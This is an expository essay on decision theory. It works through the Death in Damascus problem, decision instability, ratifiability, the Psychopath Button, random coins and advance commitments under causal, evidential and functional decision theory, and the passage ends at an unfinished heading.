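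Somerset Maugham used a version of the story in his play *Sheppey* (1933), and *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) traces others back to the ninth century. Gibbard and Harper turned it into a decision problem by giving Death an appointment book. The book lists a time and a city for each person, who dies if and only if he is in that city at that time. The entries are made weeks ahead, based on highly reliable predictions. The man knows all this and knows that he has an appointment tomorrow, but not in which city. Being in Aleppo tomorrow would therefore give him strong evidence that the book lists Aleppo, and likewise for Damascus.

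By the time the man meets Death, he can no longer affect the entry, and Death will go to the city in the entry. The man can still go to either city. His opinion about the entry can also still change, because anything he learns about his own plans is evidence about which city is written in the book.

### The case with and without a fare

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, gives life a utility of 100 and death a utility of 0, and makes the two cities equally good places to be:

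| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 100 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 100 | 0 |

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, fleeing costs $1, the traveller values her life at $1,000, and Death predicts perfectly:

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999 | −$1 |

Neither version is unstable for an EDT agent. If Death is infallible, she expects to die in whichever city she chooses. Without a fare, both options are worth $0 to her, so she is indifferent. With the fare, staying is worth $0 and fleeing is worth −$1, so she stays. An FDT agent also stays, because she treats Death's forecast as depending on the output of her decision procedure.

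### Why a CDT agent keeps changing her mind

A CDT agent can't affect where Death goes, so she uses the same probabilities to evaluate both options. If d is her credence that he will be in Damascus, then in the version with the fare

EU(stay) = 1000 × (1 − d)

EU(flee) = 999 × d − 1 × (1 − d) = 1000d − 1

and fleeing looks better whenever d is above 0.5005.

Suppose she feels sure that she will stay. Death is a perfect predictor, so she is sure that he will be in Damascus. Staying is then worth nothing and fleeing is worth $999, so she decides to flee. Once she feels sure of that, she is sure that Death will be in Aleppo. Fleeing is now worth −$1 and staying is worth $1,000, so she decides to stay, and the process starts again. Her arithmetic is correct at every step. Her only new evidence comes from her own changes of plan, and each change is evidence that Death will be in the city she has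 just chosen.

This is *decision instability*, in which leaning towards one option makes another look better. Newcomb's problem doesn't have it, because taking both boxes looks $1,000 better to a CDT agent than taking one, however confident she is that she will take both.

Richard Jeffrey introduced *ratifiability*, the requirement that an option still look best on the assumption that the agent will take it, to bring evidential decision theory closer to the causal theorists' verdicts. In symbols, A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B,

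Σ P(Sᵢ | A) × U(A and Sᵢ) ≥ Σ P(Sᵢ | A) × U(B and Sᵢ)

where the weights on both sides assume that she will do A. Taking both boxes passes this test in Newcomb's problem, and taking one box fails it by $1,000. In Death in Damascus both options fail. If she assumes that she will stay, fleeing looks $999 better. If she assumes that she will flee, staying looks $1,001 better.

Death doesn't have to be infallible for this to happen. If he forecasts correctly with probability q, an agent who is sure she will stay values staying at 1000(1 − q) and fleeing at 1000q − 1. Staying is ratifiable only if q is at most 0.5005. Without the fare, neither option is ratifiable once q exceeds 0.5.

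### Deliberating to a resting point

The agent in the last example jumped from being sure of one plan to being sure of the other. Brian Skyrms, in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), modelled agents who change their minds more gradually, revising their credences about what they will do as they deliberate. Solomon describes the process as a loop in which the agent works out the expected utility of each option, raises her credence that she will take the one that looks best, adjusts her other credences to fit, and repeats this until nothing changes.

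Skyrms says that a rule for revising credences in this way "seeks the good" if it makes the agent more confident that she will take an option only when that option's expected utility is above her current average. The average is taken over all her options, each weighted by her credence that she will take it.

Suppose, as *Cheating Death in Damascus* does, that the traveller starts out 90% confident that she will stay. Since Death is infallible, she is also 90% confident that he will be in Damascus. Staying is worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100, and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899. Her present prospects are worth 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $899 = $179.90. Fleeing is worth more than that and staying is worth less, so she should become less confident that she will stay.

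How much less depends on the rule. The path below assumes that each revision moves her half the remaining distance to the point where the two options are equally good.

| Revisions made | Credence that she will stay | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | $100 | $899 |
| 1 | 70% | $300 | $699 |
| 2 | 60% | $400 | $599 |
| 3 | 55% | $450 | $549 |
| At rest | 50.05% | $499.50 | $499.50 |

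To find the resting point, write x for her credence that she will stay, which is also her credence that Death will be in Damascus. The two options are equally good when

1000(1 − x) = 1000x − 1

so 2000x = 1001 and x = 0.5005. She comes to rest 50.05% confident that she will stay and 49.95% confident that she will flee. She then thinks Death slightly more likely to be in Damascus, by a tenth of a percentage point. That difference makes fleeing look $1 safer, which exactly offsets the fare.

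If she makes larger revisions, she may overshoot. A first revision three times as large would take her from 90% to 30%, where staying is worth $699 and fleeing $300, and the next would take her back up to 60%. Armendt notes that an agent who revises continuously never swings back and forth, and that one who revises in separate rounds will still settle if her revisions shrink enough.

In the version without a fare, the resting point is 50% and each option is worth 50 on Solomon's scale. The higher the fare, the further the resting point moves from 50%. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, values survival at 10 and makes fleeing cost 1. Solving 10(1 − x) = 10x − 1 gives a credence of 55% in staying and 45% in fleeing. Khan gives 47.4% for fleeing, but this seems to leave out the fare when the traveller flees and dies.

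The philosopher James Joyce argued in 2012 that a rational agent uses all the relevant information that is freely available to her, so the traveller shouldn't simply act on her first calculation. When she calculates that fleeing is worth $899 and staying $100, she learns something about what she is likely to do, and therefore about where Death is likely to be, that her starting credences didn't take into account. On Joyce's view, she isn't ready to choose until she would learn nothing new from further calculation, which happens only at the resting point.

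Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, reaches the same point from a different principle, which he names Piaf's maxim after Edith Piaf's song "Non, je ne regrette rien". It says that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. In one form, it requires an option's desirability to her now to equal the desirability she now expects it to have for her later. Arntzenius argues that EDT violates this in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent sees the boxes' contents after choosing. Beforehand, she prefers taking one box, although she knows that she will rank taking both higher whatever she sees. CDT passes that test, but he regards decision instability as a real problem for it. A traveller who sets off for Aleppo because she was initially 90% confident that she would stay can foresee that she will soon wish she had stayed.

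### What the resting point settles

An agent whose credences have stopped changing must still choose which city to be in tomorrow. Joyce holds that the two options are then tied, so the agent may pick either.

Arntzenius requires a rational agent to be at the resting point when she decides. He uses step-by-step deliberation only to help us see that such a point exists, since an ideally rational person would have had the right credences from the start. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, he thinks CDT determines only what she should believe about her choice, not which acts are rational. Armendt reads him as recommending a "mixed act", but on this account she performs one simply by acting while her credences are at the resting point. On either reading, he doesn't tell her which city to choose.

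Armendt doesn't think she has to reach the resting point. He holds that at each moment CDT endorses whatever has the highest expected utility by her current credences. If she must act while she is 90% confident of staying, she should flee, and if she has time to reach the resting point, she may do either. Deliberation takes time, and it can be rational to stop early. He also allows anyone who can see where her deliberation is heading to skip the calculations and "just pick", which is useful because the resting point is often hard to calculate when the payoffs are uneven.

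One difficulty is how to value the state of indecision itself. Skyrms gives it the average of the options' values, which is $499.50 at the traveller's resting point. But the traveller knows that Death is infallible, so she is certain to die. She also has a 49.95% chance of paying the fare, so her prospects are worth about −$0.50.

Schwarz's *Decision problems without equilibria* argues that indecision is unstable too if Death can foresee how it will end. The traveller is then certain to die if she remains undecided. But she doesn't know where Death is waiting, so by the causal calculation a firm decision for either city would give her about an even chance of survival. Indecision therefore looks worse than deciding firmly on either city, and neither firm decision is ratifiable. Schwarz also describes a Death who is right 60% of the time about firm decisions and always right about how indecision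 ends. In that case it seems sensible to decide firmly on either city, which gives her a 40% chance of survival, although she will then think that the other city would have given her 60%.

In a comment on the post, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow replies that indecision shouldn't count as one of her options. If it does, the deliberational theory contradicts itself, because it requires her to end up evenly divided between the cities but also rejects indecision as worse than either. Schwarz agrees that indecision isn't a further option, but says that a theory which recommends it must still account for its disadvantages. He considers whether every choice in such a case is irrational, decision theory gives no answer, it is indeterminate what she may do, or some backup rule applies, but he doesn't settle on any of these.

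Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that the mixed-decision approach of Arntzenius and David Wallace gives the wrong expected utilities in many unstable cases, and tentatively defends Joyce's version instead.

### The Psychopath Button

Andy Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007) made instability a central topic in the debate over CDT. In the Psychopath Button, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. *Intentions and instability* gives figures for a similar case about androids. With those figures, pressing is worth 5 to Paul if he isn't a psychopath and −95 if he is, and refraining is worth 0. If p is his credence that he is a psychopath, the expected value of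 pressing is 5 − 100p.

Suppose he starts with p at 1%. Pressing is then worth 4, so CDT favours it. If he becomes sure that he will press, and p rises to 95%, pressing is worth −90 and he should refrain. If he becomes sure that he will refrain, p returns to 1% and pressing looks better again. His deliberation settles when p is 5%, at which point he is about 4% confident that he will press. On Joyce's view, he may then either press or refrain. This is harder to accept than the same verdict in Death in Damascus, because 95% of the people like Paul who press die, while those who refrain only miss a small benefit.

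Egan thinks pressing is clearly irrational. As he reads it, CDT ranks an agent's acts by the results she can expect from them, given her initial views about causes and effects. He objects that CDT therefore endorses acts that the agent confidently expects to cause the worse outcome.

Armendt replies that this misstates CDT, which uses the agent's current views. He uses another of Egan's cases, Murder Lesion, to show this. Mary is a good shot who is deciding whether to shoot a rival. Hitting him is worth 10, missing is worth −10 and not shooting is worth 0. But most people who shoot have a brain lesion that causes both murder attempts and bad aim. While Mary thinks she is unlikely to have the lesion, CDT favours shooting. Once she notices she is about to shoot, she has reason to think she has it, and from then on CDT favours not shooting. It never endorses an act that she expects, at that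 moment, to cause the worse outcome.

Armendt also questions the intuition behind the case, seeing no reason to stop deliberating after exactly one step, as Egan's readers do. They go from "I would hit him" to "if I'm going to shoot, I probably have the lesion". If they took another step, they would notice that a Mary who holds back probably doesn't have the lesion and would have hit her target if she had shot.

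This answers the charge as Egan states it, but telling Paul, at his resting point, that he may press is still uncomfortable. Armendt accepts that an agent in an unstable problem can foresee regretting whatever she does, and doesn't count this against her choice. But Paul's possible regrets are very unequal. If he presses and is a psychopath, he would have been 95 better off refraining, whereas if he refrains and isn't one, he would have been only 5 better off pressing.

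Other defenders of CDT reject the example on different grounds. Joyce suggests that the way Egan frames his cases, together with people's aversion to losses, may explain the intuition. *Intentions and instability* bases its defence of CDT on whether an agent's options are acts or decisions to act. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019) also denies that the button refutes CDT.

Ahmed (2010) argues in *Smokers and psychos* that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. This defends CDT only for people who are already comfortable taking both boxes. Someone who accepts the conditional but is certain that Paul shouldn't press the button could just as well conclude that Newcomb's problem refutes CDT too.

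### A defect in the theory, or a feature of the case?

Causal theorists can reply that instability is to be expected in cases like Death in Damascus, because the traveller's evidence changes as her plans change, and a theory that ignored this would be worse. Armendt compares CDT to an adviser who changes his advice as relevant information comes in, not one who wavers for no reason. Solomon adds that in the version without a fare, the traveller will regret either choice equally, so she should be indifferent between them. EDT gives the same answer, so this indifference does not seem to count against CDT.

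The $1 fare makes this defence less convincing. *Cheating Death in Damascus* objects that Joyce's traveller will sometimes pay to flee even though she is sure to die in Aleppo. A causal theorist can reply that she is sure to die wherever she goes, but not sure that Death is in Aleppo. While she remains undecided, she thinks Damascus is very slightly more dangerous, and she pays the dollar to avoid that extra danger. The reply is consistent, but it requires her to set aside her knowledge that if she goes to Aleppo, Death will be there. Whether she should do so is the same question that divides one-boxers from two-boxers.

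A separate complaint is that CDT gives no definite advice. Schwarz wants decision theory to work as an instruction for building an ideal agent, so it has to connect her beliefs and desires with what she does, not only with what she expects to do. "Just pick" partly meets this demand by producing an act, but it gives her no reason to save the dollar.

Some causal theorists have tried to get firmer advice by changing how the agent evaluates her options. Solomon considers allowing her to be averse to risk. His main example is the Frustrater, which Jack Spencer and Ian Wells published in 2019. An agent may take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes, which hold $100 between them. A reliable predictor put all of it in one box if he forecast that she would take the other, and $50 in each if he forecast that she would take the envelope. Whatever her credences, the expected values of the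 two boxes add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more and CDT never favours the envelope. But people who take a box usually find it empty, and Spencer and Wells think she should take the envelope.

Solomon replies that an agent who dislikes risk can take the envelope for causal reasons. He uses Lara Buchak's theory, in which the agent starts from an option's worst outcome and gives reduced weight to her chances of doing better. Suppose she squares those chances, and her credences are 50% that the predictor forecast the envelope and 25% for each box. A box is then worth 50 × (0.75² + 0.25²) = $31.25, less than the envelope's $40. The result doesn't hold for every attitude to risk or every set of credences. Solomon takes no side on whether such risk aversion is rational, but says that if it isn't, the intuition favouring the envelope may also be mistaken.

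Death in Damascus offers no safe option of this kind, so risk aversion makes less difference. If the traveller squares her chances in the same way, staying is worth 1000(1 − x)² and fleeing is worth 1000x² − 1. These are equal at x = 0.5005, the same value as before. Solomon himself says it is an open question how causal theorists should respond to pure instability.

In a comment on Schwarz's post, Gallow sketches a different rule. He thinks a choice is valuable because it makes the world better than the alternative would have, and that an agent should take the option whose choice would give her the best news about the size of that improvement. He applies this to Schwarz's case Dionysos in Damascus, in which an agent can go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs. If the god Dionysos has forecast Aleppo or Damascus, going to the forecast city is worth −1 and going to the other of the two is worth 0.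 If he has forecast Homs, he will release a gas that makes going to Aleppo or Damascus worth −25. In Homs another god will torture her, which is worth −20 if Dionysos has forecast Homs and −10 otherwise.

Homs is the only ratifiable choice, because an agent who is going there expects the gas to be in the other two cities, yet choosing it looks crazy. By Gallow's rule, she should go to Aleppo or Damascus. If she does, she will think she is 9 better off than she would have been in Homs, whereas if she goes to Homs, she will think she is only 5 better off than she would have been elsewhere.

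Under the same rule, Paul should not press the button. With the figures above, if he pressed, he would learn that he was making things 90 worse on average than by refraining. If he refrained, he would learn that he was making them only 4 worse than by pressing. In Death in Damascus with the fare, if the traveller stayed, she would learn that she was $999 worse off than if she had fled, and if she fled, she would learn that she was $1,001 worse off than if she had stayed. She should therefore stay and keep her dollar, even though the rule gives her no influence over where Death goes.

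## What an advance commitment recommends in Death in Damascus

The traveller meets Death after he has filled in his appointment book. Suppose instead that she learns of the arrangement before he writes the entry, and can bind herself then to one city or the other. Death will foresee what she has bound herself to do, so her binding influences the entry. If he is infallible and the trip to Aleppo costs $1, her options are worth

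Bound to Damascus: $0

Bound to Aleppo: −$1

She should commit to staying in Damascus. CDT and EDT agree on this, as they did about committing before a blackmailer makes his forecast. If the trip is free, both commitments have zero value, so she has no reason to prefer either.

The commitment is worth very little to her even when there is a fare. An unbound CDT agent's prospects at her resting point are worth about −$0.50, so a device that held her to Damascus would be worth about 50 cents. By contrast, a device that held the target to refusing in the 10/100 blackmail game, with a 99% accurate forecaster, was worth 8.9 of the 10 the blackmailer demanded.

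An advance commitment can keep a blackmailer away, but it can't keep Death away. A target who will refuse to pay wants the blackmailer to predict her correctly, because his mistakes hurt her. The traveller survives only if Death predicts wrongly, and committing to a city makes her easy to predict. She does better by committing only if it lowers Death's chance of finding her or makes being found less bad.

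### When Death forecasts one city better than the other

Suppose that Death is right 90% of the time about people who will be in Damascus, but only 60% of the time about people who will be in Aleppo. If the traveller binds herself before he makes his forecast, her options are worth

Bound to Damascus: 0.1 × $1,000 = $100

Bound to Aleppo: 0.4 × $1,000 − $1 = $399

She should commit to going to Aleppo, which raises her chance of survival from 10% to 40%. The fare is so small that she should pay it whenever Death's accuracy about Damascus exceeds his accuracy about Aleppo by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

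Once the entry exists, a CDT agent won't settle on Aleppo. If she is sure she will go there, she thinks there is a 60% chance Death is there, so Aleppo is worth $399 to her and Damascus $600. If she is sure she will stay, Damascus is worth $100 and Aleppo $899. She stops deliberating when she is 20.1% confident of staying. If she then picks a city with those odds, and Death forecasts her pick with his usual accuracy, she gets 0.201 × $100 + 0.799 × $399 = $338.90 on average. She would have averaged about $60 more by binding herself to Aleppo beforehand.

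### Committing to a coin

The traveller can commit to going wherever a coin sends her, rather than to a particular city. If Death knows how she has weighted the coin but can't predict how it will fall, his best plan is to wait in the city where it is more likely to send her. She then survives only if the coin sends her to the other city, so her chance of survival is the smaller of the two probabilities.

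The blog post *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* describes a weaker opponent, Average Death, who draws his own city at random with the same odds as hers. If she goes to Aleppo with probability p, they end up in different cities with probability 2p(1 − p).

| Chance that the coin sends her to Aleppo | Her chance of survival if Death waits in the likelier city | Her chance of survival against Average Death |
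|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% |
| 30% | 30% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 32% |

If Death waits in the likelier city, it is best to commit to tossing a fair coin. This gives her a 50% chance of survival and a 50% chance of paying the fare, which is worth $499.50, compared with nothing for a commitment to either city. Against Average Death, the fare makes it very slightly better to favour Damascus. If p is her probability of paying the fare, the commitment is worth 2000p(1 − p) − p dollars, which is highest when p is 1999/4000, or 49.975%.

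A CDT agent at her resting point would instead flee with a probability of 49.95%. She treats Death's odds as fixed while finding her best reply, then requires them to match hers. An agent who commits in advance treats Death's odds as varying with her own from the start. The difference between the two methods is worth about an eightieth of a cent here, but it can be worth hundreds of dollars when Death can foresee more.

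The traveller needs to bind herself to obey the coin, and a resolution may not be enough. Suppose she resolves to follow a fair coin, and it sends her to Aleppo. She thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so she can save $1 by ignoring the coin and staying in Damascus, at no extra risk. If she reasons like this, she will stay however the coin falls, and Death will be waiting for her there.

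### Random choices and patternless ones

The coin helps only if Death can't predict how it will land. *Cheating Death in Damascus* distinguishes a truly random coin from a pseudo-random one, which looks random to the traveller but which Death can predict. She might decide to flee if the millionth digit of π is odd. She doesn't know whether it is, but Death can work it out. The paper assumes that any coin she tosses in her head is pseudo-random, because otherwise Death would not be the near-perfect predictor that the case requires.

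*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) draws a similar distinction in Newcomb's problem between unpredictable physical processes and "randomization" by mental operations. Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomizes, which the paper calls an unmotivated restriction. It adds that people in the standard problem typically have no reason to randomize, though they might gain from it if the predictor relied on several somewhat unreliable simulations of their thinking. A one-boxer has little reason to flip a coin because she wants the predictor to forecast her correctly, whereas the traveller in Death in Damascus wants Death to predict her wrongly.

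### Dicing with Death

Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) uses a coin toss to argue against CDT. Death has already made his entry when a merchant offers to sell the traveller the result of a fair coin toss for a small fee. If she accepts, she will go to Aleppo on heads and stay in Damascus on tails. Death has foreseen whether she will accept, but he can't predict the toss.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* calls its version Random Coin. The coin costs $1, travel to Aleppo is free, and Death infallibly predicts which city anyone who doesn't buy the coin will be in. Death may be in either city and the coin may land either way, so there are four possible states.

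| | Death in Aleppo, heads | Death in Aleppo, tails | Death in Damascus, heads | Death in Damascus, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flee to Aleppo | $0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Buy the coin | −$1 | $999 | $999 | −$1 |

She is certain to die without the coin and has an even chance of surviving with it, so buying it is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499. If she could bind herself before Death wrote his entry, she would commit to buying the coin.

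A CDT agent who meets the merchant afterwards doesn't buy. If d is her credence that Death is in Damascus, then

EU(stay) = 1000 × (1 − d)

EU(flee) = 1000 × d

EU(coin) = 500 − 1 = 499

The values of staying and fleeing add up to $1,000, so whatever she believes about Death, at least one of these free options is worth $500 or more and looks at least $1 better than the coin.

The same argument works for any fee above zero. By the CDT formula, a fair coin that chooses between two options is worth the average of their values, which can't be higher than the larger value, so the fee makes the coin worse than the better option. This is part of a wider difficulty about choosing at random. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, considers several justifications for the practice and concludes that it is hard to make sense of without accepting some difficult consequences.

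Risk aversion doesn't make the coin the better choice either. If the traveller squares her chances of doing better than the worst outcome, the coin is worth 1000 × 0.5² − 1 = $249, while the better of the two cities is always worth at least $250.

Death doesn't have to be infallible for the coin to be a good commitment. Suppose he is right with probability q about anyone who doesn't buy it, whichever city she chooses. A traveller without the coin then survives with probability 1 − q, so buying it is the better policy when

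499 > 1000 × (1 − q)

which rearranges to

q > 0.501

Buying the coin is worthwhile if Death's accuracy exceeds 1/2 + c/L, where c is the coin's price and L is the value of the life at stake. If L is $1,000, a $100 coin is worth buying when Death is more than 60% accurate, and any price below $500 is worth paying when Death is infallible.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* calls it hard to believe that even firm defenders of CDT would refuse to buy the coin if they were really in this situation. Its argument applies to the versions of CDT that Joyce and Arntzenius defend, and a note acknowledges that some other version might recommend buying it.

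### Replies on behalf of CDT

Schwarz answered Ahmed in a blog post also called *Dicing with death*. He points out that a CDT agent's deliberation seems to leave her evenly divided between the cities and certain not to buy the coin. Something other than deliberation must then settle where she goes, and it will look like chance to her. Whether she does badly depends on whether Death can predict the result. With the sums above, the average payoffs seem to be as follows.

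| What Death can predict | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how her indecision ends | $500 | $499 |
| The coin, but not how her indecision ends | $500 | $0 |
| How her indecision ends, but not the coin | $0 | $499 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

The EDT agent pays for the coin in the top row because she expects Death to foresee any firm decision. In the next row she cannot escape him, while the CDT agent's indecision still gives her an even chance of escape. Ahmed's objection therefore works only if Death can predict how the CDT agent's indecision ends but not how the coin falls.

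Even then, Schwarz denies that CDT recommends indecision, since any firm choice looks better to the agent than an indecision whose outcome Death can foresee. But CDT endorses none of her other options either, because she still can't settle on a city, and if she becomes sure that she will buy the coin, going straight to Aleppo looks better by the amount of the fee.

Schwarz finds this awkward but thinks it has some intuitive appeal. He asks the reader to imagine that the fee is the loss of both arms. A traveller who is confident that she will accept this loss should think Death is about equally likely to be in either city. She could then keep her arms and go straight to Aleppo with the same chance of survival. He suggests that people may favour the coin because they assume some option must be rational and can see that going straight to either city is not.

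This makes the coin look less attractive, but a traveller who acted on the argument would die, because an infallible Death would have foreseen that she would go straight to Aleppo. If losing her arms is worth less than $500 to her on this scale, she would have bound herself in advance to pay. Schwarz also grants that decision theory might need a further rule for problems like this. If the rule ranked states of mind by the expected value of being in them, deciding to use the coin would rank highest.

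In *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation at the London School of Economics, Lu (2018) accepts Ahmed's calculation but disputes his conclusion. Lu argues that if the traveller can reason herself into choosing at random, she has no reason to pay a merchant for a coin. She could also toss the penny herself instead of handing it over. These are good replies if Death can't predict the free method, because it is then as useful as the merchant's coin, but Ahmed's case assumes that Death can predict it.

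Lu doubts that this assumption makes sense. On Joyce's view, the traveller has no reason for the city she finally picks, so her pick seems random to her. Lu considers two ways Death might foresee it. Death might use statistics about her past behaviour, but she has never been in this situation before. He might also simulate her reasoning, but the simulation would stop at the same resting point.

The objection to simulation infers too quickly that Death can't predict the traveller's pick because she can't predict it herself. Something in her brain must settle which city she picks, and a sufficiently detailed simulation could include it even though she has no access to it. Her pick would then seem patternless to her without being random. Lu is more justified in asking for some explanation of Death's powers, because the verdict on the coin depends on their exact limits.

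Lu also compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of penalties. The kicker has a gadget that randomizes the direction of her shot and leaves a small scar on her hand. In Penalty Kick 1, the goalkeeper watches her movements and expressions to predict where she will shoot. Using the gadget as she kicks deprives him of that information, and CDT recommends it. In Penalty Kick 2, he makes his prediction when she walks onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks she should not use the gadget here, because it can't affect a prediction he has already made. On this view, people who want to buy the merchant's coin are treating Death like the goalkeeper in Penalty Kick 1.

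But if the goalkeeper saves 99% of shots with his eyes closed and can't foresee what the gadget will do, players who use it in Penalty Kick 2 score half the time, compared with 1% of the time for players who don't use it. A player who could settle her plan before walking onto the pitch would choose to use it. Someone who thinks the traveller should buy the coin will probably think the kicker should use the gadget too.

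Lu concedes that causal decision theorists will do badly if the case is coherent and the traveller can't randomize for free, but blames the situation, observing that one could just as easily invent a demon who punishes people for deliberating the way CDT requires. In reply to similar complaints about Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it is unfair to punish an agent for how she reaches her decisions, but see nothing unfair in responding to a prediction of what she will do. Death doesn't care how the traveller reasons, and would find an EDT agent just as reliably if she refused the coin.

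### Death on Olympus

The replies about indecision and chance don't apply as easily to Death on Olympus, another case from *Cheating Death in Damascus*. The traveller can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Death predicts where she will be and goes there. If she avoids him, she will live for ever, which is worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on Olympus, she can talk to the gods afterwards, which is worth $1,501. Dying there is therefore worth $1,501 − $1,001 = $500, and surviving there is worth $1,000 − $1,001 = −$1.

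| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Both cities dominate Olympus, because each gives the agent more than Olympus does, wherever Death is. A CDT agent therefore never chooses Olympus, whatever her credences and however long she deliberates. She goes to one of the cities, where an infallible Death finds her and she gets nothing.

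A traveller who could bind herself before an infallible Death made his prediction would commit to climbing Olympus, which is worth $500, while either city is worth $0. CDT recommends this commitment at that stage because it would cause Death to go to Olympus. If Death is fallible but accurate enough, committing to climb is still the best of the three fixed commitments. If he is right with probability q wherever she goes, Olympus is worth 500q − (1 − q) and either city is worth 1000(1 − q). Climbing is better when 1501q > 1001, or q is above about 67%.

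The case still depends on Death being able to predict which city a CDT agent will pick. If he couldn't, an agent equally likely to pick either city would survive half the time and get $500 on average, the same as she would get by climbing Olympus. If the conversation with the gods were worth slightly more, climbing would be the better option.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* presents the case as a counterexample to every standard version of CDT. The only exception it identifies is a theory Wolfgang Spohn published in 2012, which also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. But convinced two-boxers already reject one-boxing, a dominated option that nearly always goes with a better result, and they can reject Olympus for the same reason. Once Death is on the mountain, a traveller who climbs gets $500 when she could have had $1,000 in either city. By the causal calculation, she gives up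 half of what was available, whereas a one-boxer gives up only $1,000 out of $1,001,000.

### Whether the verdicts depend on the idea of commitment

An EDT agent reaches all these verdicts without asking what she would have committed to. An FDT agent does too, if Death's forecast depends on her decision procedure. The last column of the table below gives the CDT agent's choice on Joyce's view.

| Case | Best advance commitment | EDT and FDT | CDT, after the forecast |
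|---|---|---|---|
| Infallible Death, $1 fare | Stay | Stay | Either city |
| 90% accurate about Damascus, 60% about Aleppo | Flee | Flee | Either city |
| Random Coin | Buy the coin | Buy the coin | Either city, without the coin |
| Death on Olympus | Climb | Climb | Either city |

In *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, Di Lavore and Román (2023) also count Death in Damascus among the problems where EDT chooses the act with the highest utility and CDT does not.

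EDT agrees with the best commitment here because the traveller learns nothing about which city Death has written down by meeting him. For each choice she might make, the probability that he will find her is the same after the meeting as before he made his forecast. In XOR Blackmail, the letter changed what paying would be evidence of, and EDT recommended a payment that the agent would have committed in advance not to make. An agent who follows her ideal precommitment both refuses to pay in XOR Blackmail and buys the coin in Death in Damascus, a combination that neither EDT nor CDT recommends.

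FDT gives the same answers as the ideal precommitment in both cases. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents don't need binding precommitments, because they can adopt the best predisposition when they need it. FDT also agrees with the commitment test about when a forecast should matter. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor looks only at people's eye colour. An FDT agent takes both boxes, because her decision procedure doesn't affect her eye colour. Committing to one box in advance wouldn't affect it either, so she would have had no reason to do so.

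*Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* tries to get the same verdicts from Joyce's version of CDT. The traveller chooses a number X between 0 and 1 instead of choosing a city. A random process then produces a number Z, and she flees if Z is less than X. Death foresees both numbers, so she dies in either city and only the $1 fare for fleeing affects her choice. If she sets X at x, she flees with probability x and expects to lose x dollars. Her best choice is 0, so she stays. The post argues that moving the randomness outside her head should make no causal difference, and that Joyce's theory is therefore unstable and amounts to a partial version of FDT.

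A causal theorist can reject this argument's assumption that, for every x the traveller considers, Death will have gone to the city where that x would send her. His location is already fixed when she chooses, so by the CDT formula she should hold it constant while she compares values of x. She would then be no closer to a decision than before. If she had fixed X before Death made his forecast, the assumption would have been correct, and CDT would then have recommended setting X at 0.

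## Does a good commitment make the later act rational?

CDT and FDT agree about what an agent should commit to before a predictor makes his forecast. They disagree about what she should do afterwards if she made no commitment. For blackmail, the argument that she should still act on the commitment she would have made runs like this:

1. It would have been best for her to be bound to refuse.
2. If it is best to be bound or disposed to do something, it is rational to do it.
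3. So it is rational for her to refuse now, even though she never bound herself.

Anyone can accept the first premise if the forecaster is accurate enough, and 99% accuracy is enough in the 10/100 game. The dispute is about the second premise.

### The case for acting as if bound

Yudkowsky and Soares come close to stating the second premise. They write that if it is rational to precommit to something, "it should also be rational to predictably behave as though one has precommitted". Their example is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where an FDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind even though she can see the million. Precommitting takes foresight and often money, and they think it inelegant for a theory of rationality to depend on it when an agent could simply act as if she had precommitted.

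They also expect a correct theory to endorse its own use, and CDT fails this test. A CDT agent who could rewrite her own decision procedure would stop using CDT for future predictions but keep using it for those already made. Some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept this and hold that rationality can be inconsistent over time.

They also argue that an EDT agent who is about to face the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what is in them. If the predictor forecasts what she will do blindfolded, and is right 99% of the time, the blindfold puts her back in the original Newcomb problem. She takes one box there, so the blindfold is worth $979,000 to her, as much as a binding device was worth to the CDT agent. An FDT agent has no use for the blindfold because she would make the same choice either way.

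Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the second premise supports taking one box without also implying that people shouldn't smoke when a gene causes both smoking and cancer. They imagine that someone offers a CDT agent two binding commitments, one to take a single box and the other not to smoke. She accepts the first because it affects the prediction, and turns down the second because it would do nothing for her health.

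They say these arguments get their force from a simpler one, that agents who act as they would have precommitted to act end up with more of what they want. They suggest it would be strange if parents had to hide decision theory textbooks from their children in case the children adopted the "correct" theory and did worse.

### Gauthier and McClennen

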